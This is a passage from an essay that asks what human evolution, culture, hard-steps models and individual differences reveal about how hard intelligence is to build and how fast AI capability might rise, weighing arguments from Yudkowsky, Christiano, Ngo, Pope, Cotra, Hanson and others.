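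Even the last mutations that built the human brain must therefore have carried sizeable advantages. Yudkowsky concludes that three things can't all be true: that the mental gap between humans and chimpanzees is small, that it took a great deal of selection to produce, and that returns on each mutation fell steeply, because evolution would have nearly stopped under those conditions. If future genetic research finds enormous selection on human brains, he thinks people should raise their estimate of the gap.

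The same numbers help explain why the human brain still has the general layout of a chimpanzee's. If a mutation is useful only alongside another, selection can't spread it until the other is common. About 300,000 generations have passed since the split, enough for about 340 mutations with a 3 per cent advantage to spread one after another. Unrelated mutations can spread at the same time, so stronger selection could improve many parts of the brain at once, but it could not easily build a complicated new organ.

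Intelligence could still have become harder to improve in two ways. First, successful mutations may have become rarer, even if each one helped as much as before. The formulas don't rule this out, because they apply only to mutations that succeeded. The steady growth of brains is evidence against a severe shortage of successful mutations, unless larger populations made up for it by producing more mutations overall.

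Second, natural selection rewards reproduction, so the formulas set a minimum for the reproductive value of each mutation, not for the amount of intelligence it adds. Yudkowsky grants an exception for runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer than the rest, so a tiny mental improvement brings a large gain in offspring. An AI working on protein folding gets no comparable reward for being slightly better, so these returns would not carry over to it.

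This exception may be larger than he suggests. Competition for allies, status or food can also favour individuals who are slightly cleverer than their neighbours. If such competition drove much of human brain evolution, the advantage per mutation could have stayed high while the intelligence gained per mutation fell. The fixation formulas don't rule this out, though a steep fall would be hard to reconcile with the size of the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

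Yudkowsky also takes humans' lack of rivals as evidence against diminishing returns. If returns diminish, stragglers should catch up with the leader. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has taken over by being far more poisonous than the rest. If intelligence worked the same way, chimpanzees should have developed primitive language in the long time hominids took to get from primitive language to full grammar. But the Neanderthals were close rivals of *Homo sapiens* until about 40,000 years ago, and our species may have helped eliminate them. The lack of competitors today therefore doesn't have to mean that our lead was large, since a small lead may have been enough to eliminate them.

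### Whether engineers face the same curve

Even if intelligence stayed fairly easy for natural selection to improve, it might still be hard for engineers to improve. But Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find each stretch of improvement easier, because they can plan several steps ahead and evolution cannot. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which engineers use everywhere but which evolution has produced only a handful of times, including in ATP synthase, a molecule that helps supply cells with energy. A half-formed wheel is no use to an animal, so selection rarely produces one through small useful steps.

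An upper bound on how hard intelligence is to build doesn't show how the difficulty changes as intelligence rises. Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if engineers who had taken 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* then needed another 90 to reach the human level. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to *Homo erectus*, but less than two million to get from there to us. Humans and chimpanzees also share most of their brain structures, so human intelligence looks like a small addition to ape intelligence, and anyone who can build the ape level should be able to add the rest.

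This is reasonable if engineers build minds in the order evolution did, but Good's example of draughts and lizards already counted against that, and no AI system has ever resembled *Homo erectus* overall. The evolutionary curve may therefore show that certain gains are possible with moderate effort without showing which gains will come last. How much search and luck evolution needed to get as far as apes is a separate problem.

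### Christiano's reply: apes were not under selection for technology

Many people also conclude from human evolution that AI will at some point improve very suddenly. Humans went from living much like other apes to dominating the planet in a few million years, and most of the visible change came at the very end. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that AI progress is more likely to be continuous, and that human evolution is only weak evidence against this.

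He explains the jump by arguing that natural selection favoured chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for designing tools, doing science or building up culture. Those tasks overlap only a little with science, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at science may have gone unused for a long time. When circumstances changed and such abilities became advantageous, they could improve quickly. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, and an individual gains little from passing on knowledge that later makes the whole species powerful.

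AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful from the start. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, while abilities that nobody is aiming for may jump. If he is right, human abilities rose abruptly because of what evolution was selecting for, and minds in general need not improve in leaps.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the researcher Richard Ngo split this reply into two claims. He gave a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AI systems. If the claims are independent, the chance that both hold is 15 per cent. But the second claim requires people to pursue every such change, and Christiano's picture of fairly smooth progress could still hold if they missed a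 few. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought the question covered a small part of the evidence.

On the first claim, he asked why no other animal has anything like human culture, and weighed three explanations:

- Culture may be of little use to animals without human-level memory, reasoning and social skills. He gave this 40 per cent.
- It may be useful to them, but in ways that natural selection does not directly reward. This explanation, which is Christiano's, got 45 per cent.
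- The skills behind it, such as learning a language in infancy, may be too complex to evolve without those other abilities. This got 15 per cent.

The first explanation rests on a simple calculation. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and a failure ends the chain, the expected length of the chain is 1/(1 − p). At 90 per cent accuracy, a skill lasts for 10 learners on average. At 95 per cent it lasts for 20, and at 99 per cent for 100. A small improvement in memory or attention can therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group retains, and the effect is larger the closer copying already is to perfect. Ngo points out that this would create an abrupt gain even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

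The second explanation is that communication requires cooperation, which is hard to establish. A speaker needs a listener who trusts them, and needs something in return. Ngo doubts that this could have held culture back for so long, because chimpanzees and other animals do help each other, and helpful behaviour can begin among relatives and spread. He nevertheless found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. That is fewer than 200 chimpanzee generations, too few for a new mutation with a 3 per cent advantage to spread. The breeding would have to be far harsher than natural selection usually is, and work mostly with genetic differences that chimpanzees already have. If it worked, it would support Christiano, because chimpanzees would have been genetically close to having those skills.

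Ngo's doubts about the second claim seem stronger. AI researchers largely gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and the field took a long time to return to what is now its main method. An automatic training process also shapes most of the detail in a modern AI system, and its designers understand little of the result. They may therefore miss a simple improvement for years while computing power keeps growing, then get a large jump when somebody finds it. They may also reward whatever is easiest to measure instead of the ability they want. Their position would then be closer to evolution's than Christiano assumes.

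*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a different objection. Natural selection can only take small steps, since children differ little from their parents. If ability still rose very fast, then some small changes to a mind must produce large gains in ability, regardless of why evolution reached them. The post calls this weak evidence that AI development will also come across such changes. One reader replied that evolution may have begun selecting for general intelligence very late and then made quick, steady progress, which would not require any small change to have produced a large gain.

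If natural selection hardly favoured intelligence until recently, as Christiano argues, then a fairly short period of selection was enough to bring apes to the human level, and intelligence must have been easy to improve over that range. His argument therefore weakens the case for a sudden jump, but it doesn't weaken the case against steeply rising difficulty and may even strengthen it.

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano in September 2021. His main point was that evolution never selected humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected their ancestors for chipping handaxes, carrying water and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also learn metallurgy and physics. Natural selection works by adding genes, he argued, and not very many genes separate us from chimpanzees. He concluded that some fairly small change to an ape brain must open up a huge range of new subjects at once,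 whatever selection was rewarding at the time. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then merely listing ways the one clear counterexample might not apply.

This is convincing evidence that such a change exists, but weaker evidence about when or how suddenly AI will come across it. Yudkowsky conceded that current training methods follow a somewhat different path, because they absorb huge numbers of shallow patterns and so reach many subjects without human depth. Such a system might gain generality gradually. He also assumes that the crucial change was to individual brains, although no individual has ever built a nuclear power station from scratch.

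### Culture as a one-time gain

The rival explanation is that humans surpassed other apes mainly because they began to accumulate knowledge. Chimpanzees have traditions too. *Chimpanzee material culture* reports that tool sets differ between communities in ways the local environment doesn't fully explain, and calls the gap between the food-getting technology of chimpanzees and human foragers "surprisingly narrow". But chimpanzee traditions hardly build on one another. Archaeologists in Ivory Coast have found stones that chimpanzees used to crack nuts 4,300 years ago, and chimpanzees there still crack nuts in much the same way.

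In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the case for culture by asking how well clever people do without the knowledge their society has collected. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha made cakes from a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of it too, but did not follow all the local preparation steps, which protect against an enzyme in the plant that destroys vitamin B1. They wasted away and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers could not, by intelligence alone, work out in a few weeks what earlier generations had learned over a much longer time.

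Henrich also argues that the size of a group that shares knowledge affects how much it can keep. Most learners do slightly worse than the best teacher, and a few do better. A large group is likely to include someone who improves on the teacher, while a small one may lose skills faster than it gains them. His main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than mainlanders and had stopped making the bone tools found in older layers. Critics dispute both the model and this reading of the archaeology, so the example is suggestive at best.

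The dates are better evidence for the role of culture. People have had brains of roughly modern size for some 300,000 years, but farming, writing, cities and science all appeared in the last 12,000, so brain growth can't explain them. Genetic change may have contributed something, but accumulated knowledge is by far the more likely cause. The earlier record supports the cultural explanation less well. *Homo erectus* and its successors made stone handaxes for more than a million years with little change in design, while their brains grew by hundreds of cubic centimetres. If knowledge accumulated during that time, it did so extremely slowly, and something other than better tools made larger brains worthwhile.

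In 2007, Esther Herrmann and her colleagues compared apes with humans too young to have learned much. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, understanding a pointing gesture, or working out what someone was trying to do. On the physical tests, children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent correct and orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tests, children averaged 74 per cent and the two groups of apes between 33 and 36 per cent.

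By that age, a child's brain is already more than two and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's. The larger brain had evidently not yet made the children any better at reasoning about objects, but they were much better at learning from others, as one would expect if humans evolved mainly to absorb culture and became good at everything else by doing so. The comparison had weaknesses. The experimenters were human, which probably helped the children in tests of communication. Many of the chimpanzees were also full-grown, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Human adults would easily have beaten the apes at the physical tasks, but the study could not show how much of that advantage comes from teaching and how much from a maturing brain.

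Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that if the cultural explanation is right, and the great advantage of humans came from crossing a threshold once, then a somewhat better brain wouldn't bring another advantage of the same size. He sketched a model in which knowledge is worth more the more of it one mind can combine. For example, suppose that each person discovers one unit of knowledge and can use a fixed share of what everyone else discovers. Among a hundred million people who share nothing, each has one unit. If they can use 1 per cent, each has about a million. Raising the share to 100 per cent multiplies this by only another hundred. A thousand people who shared everything would have a thousand units each, far fewer than each of the hundred million who shared 1 per cent.

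He replied that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. People pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy skills exactly or duplicate their most capable members by the thousand. He also pointed to the printing press, which seemed to bring larger gains than writing had, contrary to what the model would suggest. He added that every gain, such as the invention of the steam engine, happens only once, and he saw no reason why such gains should have ended with our species. This last point is a prior about how technology tends to develop. It may well be right, but the fossil record isn't evidence for or against it.

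A second possible threshold is generality. People can grasp ideas that chimpanzees can't represent, such as the number 37, and perhaps anyone who can do that can in principle understand everything. Yudkowsky found this much less plausible, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited paper and patience, such a person could carry out by hand every step of a program that simulates a great mathematician, but would still not understand linear algebra.

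### Pope's case that AI has no such jump ahead

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, used the cultural explanation to argue that AI should not be expected to repeat the human jump. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden burst of general ability during AI training. In most animals, he wrote, nearly everything a generation learns is lost when its members die. Only genes carry information forward, and they change very slowly. Human culture let people pass on part of what they learned, so learning began to accumulate across generations.

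Pope estimated that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes, even if only one part in 10,000 of what brains learn gets into the culture. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments per generation, while natural selection makes one. The estimate depends on counting one adjustment to a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which is little more than a convenience. Pope thinks the estimate is conservative because learning is probably the better process, and his argument only needs the ratio to be very large.

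On Pope's account, human brains improved gradually, and their vast capacity for learning was wasted until people could pass on what they learned. AI developers don't waste capacity on that scale. They tune the training process on smaller models and then put most of their computing power into one large run, rather than training millions of small models from scratch and deleting them after each tiny change to the design. OpenAI, for instance, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Pope therefore sees no billionfold unused capacity that AI developers could start using.

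Language models also start with knowledge that people have already accumulated, because developers train them on a huge variety of internet text, which contains much of what people have written down over several thousand years. The models don't have to discover farming or algebra, so they can't get the benefit of accumulated knowledge a second time merely by becoming able to read it.

The most serious weakness in this argument is that AI systems may have a smaller bottleneck of their own. Much of what a model works out during a task is lost when the task ends, unless developers save it and use it in later training. A system that kept everything useful its copies learned would resemble a society that had just acquired writing. The gain would probably be much smaller than the one Pope describes, because developers already use a large part of their computing power for training, which has lasting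 results. It could still be large by the standards of ordinary technology.

Pope accepts that a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems contribute to AI research or collect new data that makes them more capable. He expects both processes to cause a smaller jump than culture did and to leave room for experiments along the way. Since neither took place in human evolution, he thinks forecasters should study them directly instead of using the evolution of humans from apes as a guide. That goes too far if it applies to every use of the example, because his argument concerns why human progress was so sudden and doesn't affect the evidence on how much selection each improvement to the brain required.

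### What remains if culture did most of the work

The claim about hardware still holds, because whatever made humans capable of culture fitted into a brain with about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky's main claim also holds in a weaker form. Brains kept growing for more than two million years without a marked slowdown, so the difficulty of improving them did not rise steeply over that range, at least when benefits are measured in offspring. This is true even if the benefit of a better brain was learning more from other people.

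But the argument no longer gives a measure of how much each improvement increased intelligence. Humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, which looks like an enormous return on a modest change to the brain. If most of that difference comes from billions of people pooling what they know, the return on the change to the brain itself could be far smaller. A machine that exceeded a person in brainpower alone, by as much as a person exceeds a chimpanzee, might then have a much smaller advantage than the comparison suggests. It would also be competing with a civilisation that had already accumulated knowledge, whereas early humans competed with animals that had almost none.

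If the cultural explanation is right, the number of AI systems and how well they communicate matter more to a forecast. A million copies of a system no cleverer than a good engineer, each able to use what the others learn, could make rapid progress even if nobody built a cleverer one. How rapid would depend on how well research scales with the number of researchers, which we can't learn from fossils.

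The evolution of humans from apes gives little evidence about how far intelligence can rise. Human brains stopped getting larger by about 300,000 years ago, when better thinking might still have been possible. Plausible reasons are the energy a brain uses and the difficulty of giving birth to a baby with a large head, neither of which applies to a data centre. Once people could rely on each other's knowledge, a still larger brain may also have stopped producing enough extra children to outweigh its disadvantages.

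## How hard a search evolution needed to produce intelligence

The first nerve cells evolved well over half a billion years ago, and the step from apes to humans took only the last few million years. Natural selection produced human intelligence from simple animals without planning, so building intelligence should not be hopelessly difficult for people, who can plan. This reasoning puts an upper bound on the difficulty. How informative the bound is depends on how large evolution's search was and how much of its success was luck.

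### The bounding argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the argument in 1976 by comparing intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before anyone built an aeroplane. Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people probably can too before long.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that evolution's success on Earth shows that intelligence is fairly easy to find only if that success wasn't a fluke. They call the evolution of intelligence "non-hard" if most planets with life would eventually produce it. If it is non-hard, one can argue that the problem must be manageable and trust human ingenuity to solve it, or propose rerunning the search on computers with genetic algorithms, which copy, mutate and select candidate programs.

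Yudkowsky argued that foresight makes each stretch easier for engineers than it was for evolution. This extends the bound to the whole difficulty curve, with the engineers' curve below evolution's at every level of intelligence. He conceded that the two curves could still have different shapes. Engineers might find everything up to *Homo erectus* vastly easier than evolution did and the rest only slightly easier, and the last stretch could then take them as long as all the earlier ones combined. He thought this unlikely because nobody had evidence for that irregularity. Progress in AI has since been irregular in a different way, as programs could write essays and working code before any robot could move through a tree as well as a squirrel.

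The bound also needs a common unit, because we measure evolution's effort in generations of animals and engineers' effort in working years and computing power. The usual way to compare them is to estimate how much computation a rerun of evolution would take.

### Attempts to measure the search

Shulman and Bostrom counted only animals with nervous systems, since engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes from about one operation per second to ten billion, depending on how detailed the simulation is. They calculated that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year, although multiplying their inputs gives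 a lower end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16, and they did not expect a century of steady improvement to close the gap.

Almost all of that total comes from small animals. Before farming, all human brains together contained fewer than 10^18 neurons, less than one ten-millionth of the world's total. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the lives of ants and flies count as trials in the search for intelligence.

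An engineer rerunning evolution would also avoid much of its waste. A lot of natural selection's power goes into contests between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and gets stuck on designs that a person would abandon. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that avoiding this waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but that they had no good basis for choosing among these numbers. Their figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and a world, which could be enormous if the world had to be realistic. They doubted that rerunning evolution would become practical.

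In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation in her *Draft report on AI timelines* to forecast when someone could afford to train an AI system that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used six "anchors", biological quantities that might indicate how much computation the training would need, of which the evolution anchor is the largest. For this anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, typically with nervous systems like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that each performed about 10^4 operations per second. Together they would perform 10^25 operations per second. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, the total is a little over 10^41 operations, the same as the result from Shulman and Bostrom's lowest inputs.

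Cotra gave this anchor 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that evolution uses computation so differently from an AI developer that evolution's total is almost useless for predicting how much a developer will need. Results since then support him on this point. The largest training runs that outsiders had estimated by 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 operations, less than a hundred-trillionth of Cotra's 10^41, and the resulting models could converse, write software and solve difficult mathematical problems. These models learned from text written by humans, so they didn't have to repeat evolution's search from scratch. But every developer can take that shortcut, so Cotra's figure now looks like a very loose upper bound and a poor estimate of the computation needed.

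### What fits into 750 megabytes

Another approach is to measure what evolution found instead of how long it searched. In his debate with Hanson about AI, which began in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that the human genome is too small to contain a very complicated design for a brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four kinds, so it carries 2 bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain.

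The brain has at least 10^14 connections between neurons. Recording one bit about each would take 12,500 gigabytes, more than 16,000 times the size of the genome. The genome is therefore too small to specify every connection, so it must instead encode compact rules for growing a brain that then learns. Yudkowsky concluded that engineers could write a fairly simple program and let it learn the rest, while Hanson expected them to need a great deal of accumulated content.

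The usual objection is that the environment supplies much of the information. Genes do nothing without a working cell to read them, and a kitten that grows up with one eye covered never learns to see properly through it. In 2006, neuroscientists estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, an eye takes ten minutes to deliver as many bits as the genome contains. Most of those bits repeat earlier ones, but years of sight, speech and teaching still add a great deal of information.

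This objection shows that an adult mind contains far more than 750 megabytes, but it is weaker against the claim that the starting design is small. Engineers can supply data too. The code that defines and trains a language model is much smaller than the genome, but the trained model can take up hundreds of gigabytes.

A more serious weakness is that a short design can be very hard to find. A random 20-character password takes up only 20 bytes but is practically impossible to guess. Unlike someone guessing a password, evolution could keep each partial success and build on it. The bounding argument depends on the path to intelligence consisting of such partial successes, which we can't determine from the size of the genome.

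### Whether the cortex runs one algorithm

A small genome could build a large brain by repeating one circuit many times. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all areas of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, perform the same basic operation and do different jobs mainly because they receive different inputs.

Experiments on ferrets give this idea some of its best support. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues rerouted nerves in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In later tests, the ferrets treated flashes as light rather than sound, though only the rerouted pathway could detect them. Similarly, many people who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille, and some use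 it to interpret the echoes of clicks they make with their tongues.

Other evidence suggests that the areas differ from birth. They lie in nearly the same places in everyone, and in 1909 Korbinian Brodmann distinguished about fifty of them under a microscope by how their cells were arranged. One layer that is thick in the visual cortex is almost absent from the motor cortex, which controls movement. The rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, and adults who lose a language area to a stroke often never fully recover their speech. The cortex also has fewer than a fifth of the brain's neurons, and the cerebellum and other parts are wired quite differently.

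The evidence fits the idea that the brain uses a common learning circuit, which genes adjust for each brain area and connect according to a plan. If that is right, evolution had to discover one main mechanism rather than hundreds, and could then produce more ability by building more of the same circuit. But finding that mechanism could still have taken a huge amount of luck.

### The planets where nobody asks

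Suppose that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligence. The inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution had produced intelligent life there, just as they would if intelligence arose almost everywhere. The other planets would have nobody to notice that intelligence hadn't evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. How much it weakens the bounding argument depends on which rule one uses to reason about one's own existence.

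Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of some chosen kind, such as all intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom use an example to compare the rules. God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each in a numbered room. Under SSA, people who haven't yet seen their room numbers should consider heads and tails equally likely. Someone who then finds a number from 1 to 10 should assign heads a probability of 100/101, because a low number is certain if the coin landed heads but has only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails. Under SIA, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many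 people. Finding a low number cancels out this difference, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

SSA and SIA disagree just as sharply about evolution. All intelligent beings find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however rare such planets are, so under SSA our existence is no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. Under SIA, someone who starts out thinking intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve should end up thinking it is 10^1000 times as likely to be easy. Even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is easy to evolve.

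SIA favours worlds with many observers in exactly our situation, on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens, rather than worlds where intelligence evolves as quickly and as often as possible. Many people distrust SIA because it implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that there are. The bounding argument would be much stronger with evidence that also works under SSA.

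### What crows and octopuses add

No selection effect requires observers to share their planet with other clever animals. So if intelligence evolved in separate lineages, which biologists call convergent evolution, that is evidence under SSA about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Crows lack the layered cortex of mammals, so problem-solving doesn't require one.

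These cases make it unlikely that the path from simple nervous systems to brains like a crow's needed extraordinary luck. They are weaker evidence about the steps before and after that. In his slides, Shulman gives three possibilities. Human intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the level of a crow, the step from crows or chimpanzees to humans may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system that all these animals inherited. Eyes show how the third could work. They evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which a shared ancestor already had.

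Clever animals may also have brains that can't be scaled up. Similarly, chess programs beat every human player, but nobody could extend their methods to make them good at everything else. The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence is weak evidence about how hard such intelligence is to evolve, because the first species to reach it tends to take over the planet and may wipe out its closest rivals. The timing of evolution gives better evidence about the last stretch before human-level intelligence.

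### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our appearance suggests intelligence is hard to evolve. Biologists can't predict how long evolution needs, on average, to produce a scientific civilisation. That time has no obvious connection to how long a star keeps a planet habitable, so the two are unlikely to be close. If the average were far shorter than the habitable period, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably far longer, and that we are among the few civilisations that evolved in time. By the estimates Shulman and Bostrom use, evolution took about 4 billion years to produce us, out of the 5.5 billion for which Earth can support life.

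Carter attributed the delay to a few hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time", meaning that its average waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), Hanson showed why the hardest step need not have taken the longest on Earth.

He imagined someone who has an hour to open five combination locks in order by guessing, without remembering earlier guesses. The locks have from one to five dials, so each takes ten times as long on average as the one before. Nearly everyone fails, and we hear only about the successes. The LessWrong forum's entry on the *great filter* quotes Hanson's averages:

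| Lock | Average time with no limit (hours) | Average time when all five open within an hour (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | none | 0.24 |

The lock that normally takes 100 hours took no longer than the one that takes 10. If it normally took a million years, the result would be almost the same. Suppose that n hard steps have small chances a₁, a₂, … aₙ of happening in each unit of time. The probability that all of them happen in order within a time t is about

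a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ × tⁿ / n!

The chances multiply the whole expression, so they cancel out when we consider only the successes. The steps are then spread like n points placed at random in the available time T. The average gap between them, including the time left at the end, is T/(n + 1), however hard each step is.

The time left at the end therefore limits how many hard steps there could have been. Among planets that complete n hard steps within the habitable period, the share that finish in the first 80 per cent of that period is 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is 21 per cent, the figure Hanson calculated for planets like Earth. For 20 steps it is about 1 per cent, and for 100 it is practically zero. Watson (2008) gives a best guess of about four steps. With four steps in 5.5 billion years, the average gap between steps would be 1.1 billion years, close to the time Earth has left.

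Yudkowsky used this result to argue that the path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*, which took 5 million years by his dates, is too short to be a hard step. With four hard steps, a given gap would be that short only about 0.4 per cent of the time. He also thought a hard step unlikely in the roughly 50 million years since our ancestors were at the level of mice. Shulman and Bostrom are a little more cautious and conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees.

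Their caution makes sense, because the calculation depends on when the step first became possible. A step that only an *Australopithecus* could take had very little time to happen. But perhaps the crucial change was a rare one that could have happened in any reasonably complex brain over the past 300 million years, and it happened in an ape. The wait would then have been long, even though the change came late. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo a step. Planets that complete every step despite such disasters are more likely to have done so quickly, so a short gap is weaker evidence that a step was easy.

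Even a step that was very hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. The most popular candidates for hard steps include the origin of life and of complex cells, and a programmer needs neither. Yudkowsky went further and argued that a problem natural selection solves after 10^100 tries still "can't be that hard in an absolute sense". That seems too confident, because no computer could make so many attempts. Engineers would have to understand the problem or copy a brain that already works. Yudkowsky also mentions the option of copying a brain, and points out that we have mice to study.

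### The case for no hard steps

Carter assumed that nothing in particular had delayed our arrival. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025, argues that conditions on Earth caused the delay, because the planet was unfit for humans for most of its history. Judging by the altitude of the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need oxygen too, though much less of it. Each step may therefore have come fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

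Scientists call many of these steps improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that earlier or parallel attempts may have died out without leaving a trace. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancestral cell absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought such a merger had happened only once, until they recognised a second case in *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestors absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out. The second explanation is that the first organism to take a step may have stopped others from taking it, by occupying the available habitat or by changing the planet. Mills and colleagues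 don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that each step could have waited for the right conditions, but that this doesn't explain the overall pattern. The major steps are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is similar to the time Earth has left. He thinks that similarity would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. He also asks what would then explain why we see no alien civilisations. He had argued in *The Great Filter* (1998) that something must make it extremely rare for dead matter to give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space.

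His point about spacing is weaker than it looks, because hard steps have equal gaps only on average, and in any single history the gaps should vary a lot. If five points fall at random on a line, the longest gap is typically around 15 times the shortest. By the dates Mills and colleagues use, the gaps between the five most popular candidates differ only by a factor of two or three, which is more regular than hard steps would normally produce. People may have picked well-spaced milestones. Better reasons to keep the model are that the gaps are similar in length to the remaining habitable time, and the lack of any sign of alien civilizations.

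If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence would be a likely result of evolution on a planet like ours, which is the premise the bounding argument depends on. Even if there were hard steps earlier, the timing makes hard steps in the later evolution of brains look doubtful. If the period in which humans could live began 400 million years ago and ends in about a billion years, we appeared less than a third of the way through it. Two hard steps within that period would both be completed that early only about 8 per cent of the time.

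Astronomers may be able to test the wider disagreement by measuring the atmospheres of distant planets. If Mills and colleagues are right, many older Earth-like planets should have plenty of oxygen. Finding many such planets would suggest that photosynthesis and the steps before it are common, but only signs of technology would show how often life then evolves intelligence.

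## What the differences between people show

Two people differ from each other far less than either differs from a chimpanzee. About 999 of every 1,000 letters in their DNA match, and their brains have the same parts in the same places. Yet one may struggle with fractions while the other founds a new branch of mathematics. If small biological differences can have such large effects, a few more small changes might produce minds well beyond the best human minds so far. Intelligence would then be easy to improve around the human level and could rise far above it.

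### John von Neumann as evidence

The usual example is John von Neumann, who made major contributions to mathematics, physics, game theory and the design of computers. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) collects his colleagues' accounts of him. Enrico Fermi told a former student that von Neumann out-thought Fermi by as much as Fermi out-thought the student. Hans Bethe wondered whether such a brain was "an evolution beyond man". When Herman Goldstine asked von Neumann how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, he recited the first chapter until Goldstine stopped him ten or fifteen minutes later.

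Fermi and Bethe both won Nobel Prizes, so their opinion of another scientist counts for a lot, but these stories are mostly about speed and memory. Eugene Wigner, another Nobel laureate and a good friend of Einstein, said he had never met a mind as quick as von Neumann's. But in his memoirs he judged Einstein's mind more penetrating and more original.

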